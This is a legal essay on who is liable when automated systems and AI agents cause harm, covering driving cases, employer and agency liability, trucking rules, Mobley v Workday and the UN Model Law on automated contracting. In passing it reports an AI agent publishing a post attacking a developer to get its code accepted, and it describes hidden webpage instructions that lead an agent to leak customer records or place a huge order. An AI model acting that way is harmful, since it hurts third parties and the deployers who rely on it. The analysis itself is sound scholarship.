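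Many users stop approving each action and instead watch for trouble, which is roughly what Uber asked Vasquez to do. The higher rate of interruptions suggests that they don't simply stop paying attention. But the study observed ordinary use and planted no errors, so we can't tell from it how many harmful actions the users missed.

Ben Green thinks that lawmakers rely on human oversight without checking whether it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. The policies may even make matters worse, because having a human in the process reassures the public about a faulty algorithm and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to its operator.

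Green would put the burden on the institution by requiring a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then have a chance to review the decision. Under a similar rule for test cars, Uber would have had to show, before removing the second operator, that one person could stay alert through hours of repeated loops. The cameras it already had could have provided that evidence.

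One objection is that imperfect supervision is still better than none. An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg, and Uber responded to her death by adding supervision. Green's proposal is compatible with this, since it lets an agency keep a human supervisor if it can show that the supervision works.

### A jury that blamed both

In a civil case, a jury can hold both the person and the company liable. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that needs constant supervision. He bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

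In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33% in *Benavides v Tesla*. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. The jury held Tesla partly liable even though McGee's distraction was at least as plain as Vasquez's.

Tesla appealed, and the award was not yet final in July 2026, when the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had filed a brief supporting the company. They asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which they said was the limit under Florida law. With $43 million in compensatory damages, Tesla would then owe about $129 million in punitive damages and about $172 million in total. A Florida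 bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could reintroduce it.

Dividing fault gives the driver a reason to watch the road and the manufacturer a reason to make sure that drivers do. It costs more than a rule that makes one person liable, because the parties must argue over each side's share. Victims may never collect the share of a driver who has no money, and the jury's percentages are hard to predict. Still, dividing fault seems to reflect the causes of such crashes more accurately than a rule that simply treats the person in the seat as the driver.

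### When it is fair to name the supervisor

A rule that holds a human supervisor responsible for what a machine does should apply only if the supervisor had a realistic chance to prevent the harm. That requires enough time to act, enough information to know that action is needed, the authority to stop the machine and a working way to stop it.

The supervisor's time to react should run from the moment when a reasonably attentive person could have noticed the problem. If the supervisor does not have to watch continuously, it should run from a clear warning, as it does with Britain's transition demand. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact should not count. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a delay before an action becomes irreversible, such as a one-hour hold on a payment.

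Information is harder to define. Uber's car repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg but displayed none of this to Vasquez, so she had only the view through the windscreen. Similarly, someone who approves an agent's command without being able to see what it will delete has not really supervised it. But a rule that excused everyone who lacked information would reward people for not looking. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, could have read the post before publication and chose not to. The rule should therefore be based on what the supervisor could readily have found out.

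An employee must also have real authority to stop an agent. Formal permission doesn't provide that if the employee expects a reprimand for slowing the work down. The means of stopping the agent must also stop everything it has set in motion. Closing a chat window is not enough if the agent has already scheduled a hundred emails.

Vasquez's case would meet most of this test's conditions. She had the authority to brake, a working pedal and, if she had been watching, two to four seconds to react. But Uber had not shown that an ordinary person could keep watching, alone, for a whole shift. A fair rule needs this as a fifth condition, and the company should have to prove it because the company sets the workload and holds the recordings. Uber already programmed cars to make mistakes on its training track to see whether recruits would catch them. It could have tested experienced operators the same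 way, and an AI company could plant harmless errors among the actions it asks people to approve.

If a company cannot show that its supervisors usually catch such errors, it should be responsible for the ones they miss. Supervisors would still be responsible for deliberately ignoring the job, and Vasquez might have been convicted under that rule too. But Uber could not have answered questions about its own conduct by pointing to her conviction.

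## Employers who answer for workers and for software

American law makes an employer liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment. This rule, called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), is the most familiar form of vicarious liability. Because Rafaela Vasquez worked for Uber, Elaine Herzberg's family could have sued the company under this rule without proving that its managers had done anything wrong. Several scholars want to extend the rule to firms that give an employee's job to software. US federal trucking rules show how such an extension might work, because they have long treated some drivers as employees of carriers that do not employ them.

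### When an employer answers

The usual test of employment is whether the firm had the right to control how the worker did the job. A restaurant can tell its cook how to chop an onion, but it hires a plumber to fix the sink and leaves the method to him. The plumber is an independent contractor, so the restaurant is not normally liable for his carelessness. Courts also consider factors such as the worker's skill and how long the work lasts.

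The scope of employment is wide. It covers a driver who speeds to finish a delivery round, and *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) points out that it can also cover an employee who disobeys orders. It probably does not cover a driver who borrows the van for a friend's wedding, because the trip serves none of the employer's purposes.

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, collects the reasons for holding employers liable for what their workers do. The employer can usually pay damages or insure against them when the worker cannot, and it chooses, trains and monitors the worker. Liability also affects how much of an activity a firm takes on. Some drivers will be careless however well a firm trains them, so a firm that is liable for all of them can expect to pay more if it sends out more vans.

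### What breaks when the worker is software

Software cannot commit a wrong for which an employer could be liable, so the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce ruled out vicarious liability for AI in England. American law has the same difficulty, but vicarious liability can still apply when an employee uses software to commit the wrong. Diamantis describes poster sellers on Amazon who agreed to fix prices and then programmed their algorithms to carry out the agreement. Because employees had designed the algorithms to fix prices, prosecutors could charge the people involved, and the law could attribute their conduct to the firms.

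Wanda Holbrook's death was harder to attribute. In 2015 a robot at a Michigan car-parts plant entered an area where it was not supposed to be and crushed her head. Her husband sued five robotics companies. He could not simply argue that one of them had killed her, so he had to look for an earlier careless act that led to her death. Some of the companies were still defending the case in November 2020.

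Respondeat superior attributes an employee's wrongful act to the employer, but when software causes an injury, there may be no such act to attribute. Many programmers work on a complex system, and any one programmer's connection to the injury may be remote. The programmers often work for a different company from the one using the software. An accident can also result from an unexpected interaction between one firm's software, another's hardware and the way a third firm uses them, even if nobody at any of the three made a mistake.

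If a legislature treats the software's act as the firm's, a court still has to decide whether the act was wrongful, and software has no state of mind or training to compare with a reasonable person's. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis proposes a statistical test under which an algorithm would count as negligent if its injury rate exceeded the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same kind of thing.

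Suppose people drive 90 million miles and injure 360 others, while automated cars drive 10 million miles and injure 20. The combined rate is 380 injuries in 100 million miles, or 3.8 per million. A system that injures 3 people per million miles is below that rate and passes, although automated cars average only 2. If automated cars later drive 90 million of the 100 million miles and neither group's rate changes, the combined rate falls to 2.2 and the same system fails.

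This gives developers a reason to keep improving, but it would not help the cyclist in the Texas example if the car's system had a good record. Judging the turn as if a person had made it would help him, though it is less fair to developers whose systems are safer overall.

### Putting software in the employee's place

Lior would make the person or firm behind an AI system strictly liable as its principal, the legal term for someone on whose behalf an agent acts. She admits that software is not really a servant, but uses the analogy to reach a rule under which the principal pays.

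This scheme drops the scope-of-employment requirement. Lior thinks an AI system exists only to serve its principal, unlike a human employee, who has a private life for which the employer does not answer. She worries more about "excessive loyalty", which could lead an AI system to take extreme measures to finish a task. The attack on Scott Shambaugh fits this description fairly well, since the agent was trying to get its code accepted.

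Lior wrote in 2020 about software built for a single purpose, and her account fits current agents less well. An outsider can hide instructions in a webpage that an agent reads, and the agent may then send the outsider its deployer's customer records. That is hard to describe as loyal service to the deployer. Making the deployer pay may still be sensible because the deployer decided what the agent could read and which records it could reach, but Lior gives different reasons.

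Her rule also needs a way to identify the principal. She considers choosing whoever sent the system on the particular task, but prefers whoever was best able to monitor and guide it. Her example is a 300-pound security robot that ran over a toddler in a Californian shopping centre in 2016. The shopping centre would probably be the principal if it sent the robot on patrol and could monitor it. If the designer knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software, the designer and the shopping centre should share liability according to how well each could oversee the robot.

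Diamantis would attribute an algorithm's act to a company only if the company both controlled the algorithm and benefited substantially from it. Evidence of control includes designing the algorithm and being able to monitor, modify, override or shut it down. Either condition alone would cover too many companies. Diamantis cites estimates that an average user values internet search at $17,500, while Google earns between $10 and $359 from each user, so a test based only on benefit might make a business that searches the web answer for Google's mistakes. A social network might have to answer for a user's crimes, even if it earned nothing from them, if control were enough.

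Uber would meet both conditions in the Tempe crash. Ventra Ionia, which ran the plant where Holbrook died, clearly benefited from the robot, but Diamantis could not tell whether it was able to modify or stop it. (Workers' compensation law normally bars a negligence claim against the victim's own employer, so the example works better for an injured visitor.)

The 2021 proposal attributes only the act to the company, so the victim must still prove that the company was at fault. Diamantis prefers this because strict liability might discourage useful inventions. His *Employed Algorithms* (2022) goes further and would make a company liable for an algorithm that meets both conditions "just as if the algorithm were a human employee". In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he concludes that most available models of vicarious liability fail the criteria for a good one.

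The most obvious objection is cost. Diamantis concedes that courts would have to examine what each company could do to the algorithm and what it earned from it, and that several companies might each have some control. He accepts this because companies could arrange their contracts to avoid a simpler rule. That may be true, but a victim with a small claim cannot afford such an inquiry, and a rule that always named the deployer as the responsible party would be much cheaper to apply.

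Others doubt the comparison with human agents. Legal agency requires the agent's consent and imposes a duty of loyalty. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that several parties control an AI agent at different levels and may build in preferences that conflict with its user's. *AI agent agency* warns that consumers may wrongly assume that the software owes them loyalty. These are good reasons not to apply all of agency law to AI agents, but they matter less to a rule that borrows only the employer's liability to strangers, since a robot that injures a pedestrian does the same harm whether or not it is loyal to its user.

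Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that existing doctrines, including respondeat superior, already attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind it. Their argument is more convincing for contracts than for accidents, where respondeat superior still requires an employee who did something wrong.

Even if the analogy succeeds, the firm cannot recover what it paid from the agent, as an employer in principle can from a careless employee, though an employer rarely finds it worth trying. Lior observes that a principal whose agent cannot be liable is really liable in its own right, and that this can affect both its recourse and its insurance cover. A firm that deploys an agent should therefore check that its policy covers more than liability for employees.

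### Trucking's deemed employees

Trucking had a similar problem by the middle of the twentieth century. A company needed federal permission to carry most freight between states, and many companies with permission leased trucks from owners who drove the trucks themselves, often for a single trip. The carrier could then say that a careless driver was an independent contractor. The driver might have no money, and an injured motorist might struggle to find out whose truck it was. Leasing also helped carriers avoid safety rules on drivers and equipment.

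The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated trucking, wrote rules to stop this, and the Supreme Court upheld them in *American Trucking Associations v United States* (1953). Congress later gave the rules a firmer legal basis, and the current statute lets the government require a carrier to take responsibility for trucks it does not own "as if" it owned them.

Under the lease rule, 49 CFR 376.12, a lease must give the carrier "exclusive possession, control, and use" of the truck, and the carrier must assume complete responsibility for operating it. The carrier's exclusive possession and control are often a fiction, because the driver may keep the truck at home, pay for its repairs and decide which loads to accept.

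A second rule, 49 CFR 390.5, defines "employee" for the federal safety regulations to include an independent contractor who is driving a commercial vehicle, so a carrier cannot escape the limits on driving hours by calling its drivers contractors. The definition does not mention damages, but some courts have used it to decide who pays for a crash. In *Morris v JTM Materials* (2002), a Texas appeals court relied on it to treat a carrier as the employer of a driver whom the truck's owner had supplied.

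Courts extended the lease rule furthest in what lawyers call logo liability. In *Wyckoff Trucking v Marsh Brothers Trucking* (1991), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a carrier could not deny employing the driver if a lease was in force and the truck displayed the carrier's sign. This made it easy for victims to identify the liable carrier from the name on the truck's door.

In 1992 the Commission added a paragraph stating that the control clause was not intended to affect whether a driver was an employee or an independent contractor. Courts disagree about its effect. Some now apply ordinary state employment law, or treat the lease as creating only a presumption that the carrier can rebut. Others still hold the carrier liable to injured strangers, reasoning that the new paragraph concerns the relationship between carrier and driver. The second reading fits the rule's history better, because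 the Commission wanted carriers to be liable to the public, and they can be without owing drivers the benefits of employment.

The definition in the safety regulations, a legal fiction meant to keep the roads safe, has also hurt drivers. In *Consumers County Mutual Insurance v P.W. & Sons Trucking* (2002), a federal appeals court used it to interpret a carrier's liability policy, which excluded injuries to employees. The court counted an injured driver as an employee even though he was an independent contractor, so the policy did not cover his injuries. A court following *Fowler* might have avoided this result.

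In *Transamerican Freight Lines v Brada Miller Freight Systems* (1975), the US Supreme Court allowed a carrier to require a truck's owner to reimburse it for losses caused by the owner's negligence, because the carrier remained responsible to the public. If the owner cannot pay, the carrier bears the loss rather than the victim.

The victim may still not be fully compensated if the carrier has no money either. Federal rules require interstate carriers of ordinary freight to have $750,000 of liability cover for heavy trucks. That figure dates from the 1980s and would be more than $2 million if it had kept up with prices. Suppose a truck causes injuries worth $5 million, and its carrier leases all its trucks and has only the minimum insurance. The deeming rule makes the carrier liable for the full $5 million, but the victim may collect only $750,000, which leaves $4.25 million unpaid. The carrier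 can close, and its owners may start another under a new name.

### Suing the broker that chose the carrier

Victims of thinly insured carriers often seek compensation from the freight broker, the company that arranged the shipment. Brokers usually own no trucks. Nearly 28,000 of them arrange transport for about a third of American freight, according to Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clears Path for Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Transportation Brokers* (2026).

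Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his tractor-trailer, stopped beside an Illinois highway. The broker C.H. Robinson had hired the truck's carrier, Caribe Transport II. Chalos Law's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules Broker Negligent-Hiring Claims Survive Preemption* (2026) reports that the carrier had only a "conditional" federal safety rating because of deficiencies in driver qualifications, vehicle maintenance and crash rate. Montgomery argued that the broker had been careless in choosing that carrier.

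C.H. Robinson replied that federal law blocked the claim. A 1994 statute stops states from regulating the prices, routes and services of carriers and brokers, but preserves their authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". Barnes & Thornburg's *No Longer a Free Ride* explains that two federal appeals courts read this exception narrowly in 2023. One of the courts reasoned that brokers do not own or operate trucks, so their choice of carrier falls outside the exception.

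On May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that view in *Montgomery v Caribe Transport II*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett read "with respect to" as meaning "concerns". A duty to choose a carrier with ordinary care concerns the trucks that will carry the goods, so states can enforce it. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* notes that the Court acknowledged an anomaly. Another part of the statute bars states from regulating brokers' intrastate services and has no matching safety exception, and the Court could not explain why Congress would have wanted the difference.

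Under the decision, Montgomery still has to prove that C.H. Robinson chose the carrier carelessly and that this caused his injuries. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, called the case close. According to Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026), he stressed that reasonable vetting and the limits on legal causation should protect brokers.

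Negligent hiring makes a broker liable for its own fault, so it involves no legal fiction. It gives brokers a reason to check carriers' safety records and may give a badly injured person a solvent defendant. But if the broker checked properly and the carrier looked safe, the victim is left with only the carrier's $750,000. Someone injured by an AI agent would face the same problem if the law required a deployer only to choose its supplier with care.

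### When supervision counts against a firm

C.H. Robinson had already lost a case in Illinois on a different legal theory. In 2004 a truck carrying potatoes for the company crashed into slow or stopped traffic and killed two people. The driver worked for a separate carrier, but in *Sperl v C.H. Robinson* (2011) an Illinois appeal court upheld a verdict of about $23.8 million against the broker because it had controlled her work closely enough to be liable for her as a principal. It had told her to monitor the load's temperature, required regular calls and threatened fines for late delivery. In Montgomery's case, the lower courts found that C.H. Robinson did not control the carrier closely enough to be liable in this way.

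It was probably right to hold C.H. Robinson liable for the potato truck's crash, since fines for lateness can encourage a tired driver to keep going. But a test based on control does not distinguish well between pressure to hurry and pressure to drive safely. A carrier that installs cameras, reviews the footage and coaches its drivers also looks more like their employer. It may then owe them employment benefits and be liable for their crashes, while a carrier that doesn't monitor its drivers can call them contractors.

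The sponsor of Texas Senate Bill 2807 complained in the Texas Senate Research Center's analysis that carriers using independent contractors had to choose between better safety and the "classification moat" that kept those drivers from becoming employees. The safety measures included automatic emergency braking and coaching based on onboard video.

The Texas Legislature responded in 2025 with Chapter 644A of the Transportation Code. The chapter bars anyone deciding whether a driver is a carrier's employee under state law from considering the carrier's use of a "motor carrier safety improvement". The term covers devices and software intended and primarily used to improve safety or compliance with safety laws, along with related training, policies and practices. The rule applies even if the carrier requires the driver to use them. Legislators had proposed a similar chapter in an earlier session,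 in *H.B. No. 2495*.

The chapter keeps the control test but excludes some of the evidence of control. It cannot change federal employment or tax law, so a carrier that fears a federal claim still has some reason not to supervise its drivers. Parties will also dispute a carrier's purpose. A camera that detects drowsiness can also show whether the driver took a long lunch, and a court would have to decide whether the carrier used it primarily for safety.

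Texas's Chapter 644A and the federal lease rule both reduce the liability risk a carrier takes on by supervising drivers, but they affect victims differently. Under the lease rule, at least as the stricter courts read it, the carrier is liable for the driver whether or not it supervises, so it gains nothing by failing to supervise. Chapter 644A lets the carrier supervise without becoming liable as an employer. That should encourage the use of safety technology, but it may make it harder for victims who rely on state employment law to recover damages from the carrier.

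Diamantis's proposal for algorithms has a similar weakness. It treats the ability to monitor and override a system as evidence of control, so a company might avoid liability by deploying an agent it cannot stop. Diamantis partly answers this by arguing that if no company had the essential powers, the employee who authorised the system without them would be at fault, and the employer would be liable for that employee in the ordinary way. This works for an agent that nobody can stop, but less well when the deployer has full power to override the agent and chooses to have another firm hold the logs.

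### A vendor as the employers' agent

In *Mobley v Workday*, Derek Mobley wants to use agency law to extend employers' duties to Workday, the company that supplies their software. The "agent" in the case is the company, not its program. Respondeat superior works in the opposite direction, making an employer liable for what a worker does.

Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* recounts that Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Suing the common supplier is much more practical than suing each employer separately, and it targets the company that could change the software for everyone.

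Workday answered that it was not Mobley's prospective employer. The federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination apply to employers, which they define to include employers' agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Mobley could proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates. She dismissed his alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates for employers.

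Whether a software supplier is an employer's agent depends on what the employer delegated to it. A supplier of spreadsheets does not become an agent because an employer uses one to sort applicants. Workday's software allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, and the judge saw no reason to treat software differently from a person who did that job.

Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that she also wanted to avoid a loophole. In her example, a vendor deliberately builds a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges and does not tell the employers who use it. The employers would not intend to discriminate, so if the law did not cover their agents, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting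 Mobley's theory.

Mobley does not have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate, because his surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group without a good enough justification. The claims cover race, sex, age and disability under federal law and some of the same grounds under California law, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*.

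In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action that other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. The deadline to join was March 7, 2026, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a notice by lawyers for the plaintiffs. A request to certify a class was still pending that spring.

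In January 2026, Workday also argued that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive reports. Two federal appeals courts read the law that way, but the age claim has survived Workday's motions to dismiss, according to Maynard Nexsen. In June the judge allowed further claims to proceed, including a theory that the software may disadvantage disabled people by relying on clues such as gaps in employment, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary.

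No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates or made a final ruling that Workday is the employers' agent. If Mobley wins on agency, applicants will be able to sue vendors as well as employers, who will remain responsible for their own hiring. Vendors will then have a reason to test their products, but also to present them as mere sorting tools and have an employee click "reject" each time, which may change the vendor's legal position even if the same people get the job.

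California has gone further by regulation. In *Raines v U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), a case about medical screening of job applicants, its Supreme Court held that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable under the state's employment discrimination law for what it does as an employer's agent. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 1, 2025, define an agent to include anyone who exercises an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, such as screening applicants, even if an automated system does some or all of the work. They also count an agent as an employer. A vendor in Workday's position therefore can't argue that the law covers only the company with the vacancy, though it can still argue that it only supplied a tool.

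The regulations also deal with supervision more directly than Texas does. Employers must keep data from their automated decision systems for four years. When someone brings a discrimination claim, a court may consider whether the company tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and what the company did about it. A company that tests and then ignores a bad result creates evidence against itself. It can't protect itself by not testing, because the absence of testing can count against it too.

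## Contracts and statements made by software

In *Mobley v Workday* the supposed agent is a company. When software itself orders goods or answers a customer, the legal question is whether the order or answer binds the firm that uses the software. Agency law settles this question for human representatives.

### Why software is not a legal agent

Suppose a café chain tells its buyer, Ana, to spend no more than $5,000 on any order. If she orders $4,000 worth of coffee, she has actual authority (permission from the chain), and the chain must pay. If she orders $8,000 worth, the chain may still have to pay if she had apparent authority, which means the chain gave the supplier good reason to believe she had permission, for example by making her head of purchasing and paying for similar orders before.

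Even if Ana had neither kind of authority, the chain can adopt the order afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Keeping the coffee while knowing how she ordered it would normally count as ratification. If the chain rejects the order, the supplier can usually sue her for claiming authority she did not have.

Software does not fit agency law because it cannot give the consent or owe the loyalty that agency requires, and a supplier cannot sue it for exceeding its authority. The commentary to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, therefore classifies programs as instruments of the people who use them and treats an unforeseen malfunction like a malfunction in any other tool.

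A $5,000 limit in a purchasing program is thus a setting, not a limit on authority in the legal sense. But the reasoning behind apparent authority also applies quite well to software, because it depends on what the chain led the supplier to believe. A supplier that has been paid for twenty orders from a firm's software has as much reason to trust the next order as if Ana had sent it, and the supplier can't see the spending limit in either case.

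### American law attributes the output to a person

Legislatures mostly avoided the question of whether software can be an agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every American state except New York has adopted, does use the term "electronic agent". The term means a program that a person uses to start or respond to transactions without anyone reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or read the resulting terms. A program and an individual can also form a contract.

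Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person "if it was the act of the person". A party can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The rule is clear enough when the dispute is over who sent an email, but it is nearly circular for an AI agent, because the section does not specify when software's output counts as a person's act. The drafters' commentary addresses this by treating the program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for what it produces. The drafters also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and they expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent to them.

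The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also covers New York. It stops a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act therefore relies on other law to establish that attribution.

Neither statute offers much help to a firm whose own software makes a mistake. Section 10 of the uniform Act lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. This may help a shopper who types 11 instead of 1, but a company whose purchasing software makes the same error has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

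### The UN rule on who made the order

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* deals with such mistakes more directly. UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted it in July 2024 and published it with an official guide. It covers any computer system that can act without human review or intervention, including systems whose output nobody can predict in a particular case. A contract formed by such a system is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it.

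Article 7 determines whose action it is when an automated system acts. If the parties have agreed on an attribution procedure, for example by accepting a trading platform's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". The user cannot escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. This is a deeming rule in substance, since it treats an order that nobody chose as the user's order. The guide justifies it by describing automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

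Several companies may be involved in one order. Suppose the café chain replaces Ana with a purchasing agent that an online marketplace hosts and that runs on another company's model, and an office manager types in the instructions. According to the guide, the user is whoever has the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and the action, who benefited, the type of contract, and what is customary in the trade or between the parties.

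Most of these factors point to the café chain, which deployed the agent, set its budget and wanted the goods. The marketplace does not become the buyer by operating the software. The office manager may be the person using the agent, but the Model Law leaves agency law in place, so ordinary rules on employees' authority attribute the manager's order to the chain. The chain need not have known about each step the agent took.

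Diamantis's proposal for algorithms requires both control and benefit, while UNCITRAL treats them as factors to weigh. The looseness of UNCITRAL's test matters less for contracts, because the buyer is usually clear from the nature of the deal.

Article 7 identifies the person behind an order, and other contract law determines what that person owes. The article does not affect any claim the café chain may have against the marketplace or the developer for supplying a bad system. Such a claim depends on the chain's contract with the supplier, which may limit what the supplier has to pay. *Amazon v Perplexity* concerns whether a shopping agent may enter a store that forbids it, which is a separate question from who is bound by the agent's orders.

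### When the other side should have known

Article 8 of the Model Law makes an exception for unexpected actions, though a state can omit the article when it enacts the law. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree on a different rule.

UNCITRAL made the article optional because some of those preparing the Model Law thought existing law on mistake was adequate and that a special rule might interfere with it. The exception covers surprising results from a system that works as designed, as well as programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders.

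Suppose the café chain tells its agent to buy 100 steel milk jugs at $20 each, for $2,000. The agent orders 10,000, for $200,000.

In one version, the seller has never dealt with the chain and often receives orders of this size from restaurant groups. Article 7 attributes the order to the chain, and Article 8 does not help the chain because the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake. The chain can still limit the loss by quickly telling the seller that it will take only 100 jugs. If the seller then resells the other 9,900 at $18, it loses $2 on each, or $19,800, plus the cost of reselling them. Under ordinary American sales law, the chain would owe roughly that amount, plus $2,000 for the jugs it kept.

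Now suppose the chain has bought between 80 and 120 jugs a month from this seller for two years. A clerk notices that the new order is about a hundred times the usual size, says nothing and rushes to ship it. If the chain could not reasonably have expected its agent to do this, Article 8 stops the seller from relying on the order, so the seller cannot claim the $200,000 or the $19,800. It is less clear whether the chain still owes $2,000 for 100 jugs. According to the guide, a court can use the article to find that there was no contract, or that a contract did not include a particular term, but whether a smaller order survives would depend on other law.

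The chain's position is weaker if its agent multiplied an order by 100 during testing and the chain deployed it anyway. The chain could then reasonably have expected the error to happen again, so it cannot use Article 8 even against the suspicious clerk. It might still succeed under the ordinary law of mistake, which the article preserves.

The test is objective and depends on what the firm could reasonably have expected, so a firm gains little by knowing little about its agents. A chain that never opened its test logs cannot easily argue that an error recorded in them was unexpected. The guide does allow for technical information that a user would not readily understand, which may help a small café more than a large chain.

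The article also deals sensibly with outsiders who hide instructions in a webpage that the agent reads. If a stranger planted the instruction to buy 10,000 jugs, an innocent seller can rely on the order, and the chain bears the loss because it exposed its agent to untrusted pages. A seller who planted the instruction knew that the chain did not expect the order and cannot profit from it. It may be hard to prove that the seller planted it, and the Model Law does not decide who bears the burden of proof.

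### Whose knowledge counts when nobody is watching

Many sellers accept orders automatically, so there is no human clerk to suspect a mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal considered this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by algorithm. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange off from outside market prices, and offers to trade nearly disappeared. The exchange's software then began closing some customers' positions by buying the currency ether at whatever price was available.

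B2C2's owner, Maxime Boonen, had written "deep prices" into its trading program to protect the firm in uncertain markets, according to Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd*. The program sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 must have known that nobody would willingly pay such a price. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the court looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the court asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that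 mistake. It considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the contract was formed.

Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five judges found for B2C2 on the contract claim. Boonen had prepared for a thin market rather than planned to exploit somebody's error. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of these trades. B2C2 would probably have lost under that approach, because a price 250 times too high is obviously a mistake.

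The majority's approach suits deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Boonen had chosen the price himself, so it made sense to ask why. The approach works less well for an AI agent that sets its own prices. The developer may never have heard of the market, and the deployer may have typed only "get a good deal". A court would find that both knew little, even if the agent's records described the other side's error and a plan to profit from it.

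The UN Model Law's drafters considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from how its system was designed and the circumstances in which it was deployed. They left the matter to judges because contract laws and situations vary too much. Article 8 still gives courts more room than *Quoine* because its test is what the other party "could reasonably be expected to have known". A court might decide that a seller who accepts orders by machine should at least compare them with the customer's past orders. Without such a standard, a seller with no checks could be legally safer than one whose software flags odd orders for a clerk.

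### Terms the parties can write themselves

The UN General Assembly recommended the Model Law to all states in December 2024, but it has legal force only where a legislature enacts it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expect such legislation to take time. Their draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offers terms that businesses can put in their contracts now. They are writing it for the European Law Institute (ELI) in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The draft is dated May 28, 2026, and the Institute has not yet approved it.

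The draft makes each party bear the legal effects of what its own system does. It offers four ways to treat an unexpected outcome and lets the parties define what counts as unexpected. For example, the café chain and its seller could agree to cap automated orders at 500 jugs and treat anything larger as unexpected.

| Draft option | What happens to the order for 10,000 jugs |
|---|---|
| A | It does not commit the chain |
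| B | The chain can object promptly if it could not reasonably have expected the order, but needs the seller's agreement to escape |
| C | The chain can reject the order or choose to keep it, with prompt notice either way |
| D | The chain escapes only if it gives prompt notice, and silence commits it |

Options A, C and D can release the buyer even if the seller suspected nothing, which Article 8 would not do. This is fair when both sides know the limit, because the seller can easily reject an order for more than 500. It would be less fair if "unexpected" depended on private settings in the buyer's software, as one of the draft's definitions allows.

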